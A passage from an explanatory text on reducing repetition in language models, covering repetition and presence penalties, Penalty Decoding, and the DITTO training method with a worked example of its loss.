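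The penalty also applies to necessary repetition, such as the brackets in a program or a name in a story. Once every digit has appeared, dividing their positive scores by 1.2 has the same effect on the choice between digits as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2, so random sampling picks wrong digits more often. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang tried to limit the side effects by penalizing only tokens that appeared recently. They also added a correction for length because strong penalties made the sentences too short.

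Qwen3's documentation suggests using a presence penalty to reduce endless repetition. This penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of each token that has already appeared. The documentation recommends values between 0 and 2 and warns that raising the penalty can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

Xu and colleagues instead changed the model itself with a training method called DITTO. They took sentences from the training data, repeated each one many times, and trained the model to make every copy less likely than the one before. If a token has probability Pₙ₋₁ in one copy and Pₙ in the next, the training loss is

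loss = −ln(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|)

where λ is a number below 1. With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 40% in one copy should have 20% in the next and 10% in the one after that. If the model instead raises the probability from 40% to 70%, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.5), or about 0.69. It is zero when the model hits the target of 20% exactly.

Xu and colleagues mixed these artificial texts with ordinary training data. The trained models repeated themselves less, without getting worse at predicting normal text. Their method, DITTO, could still discourage useful repetition, such as the chorus of a song. It also targets exact copies of a sentence, while thinking models often repeat the same reasoning in different words before they start repeating themselves exactly. DITTO might stop the final loop in such a case, but the model could still be stuck on the same step of the problem.
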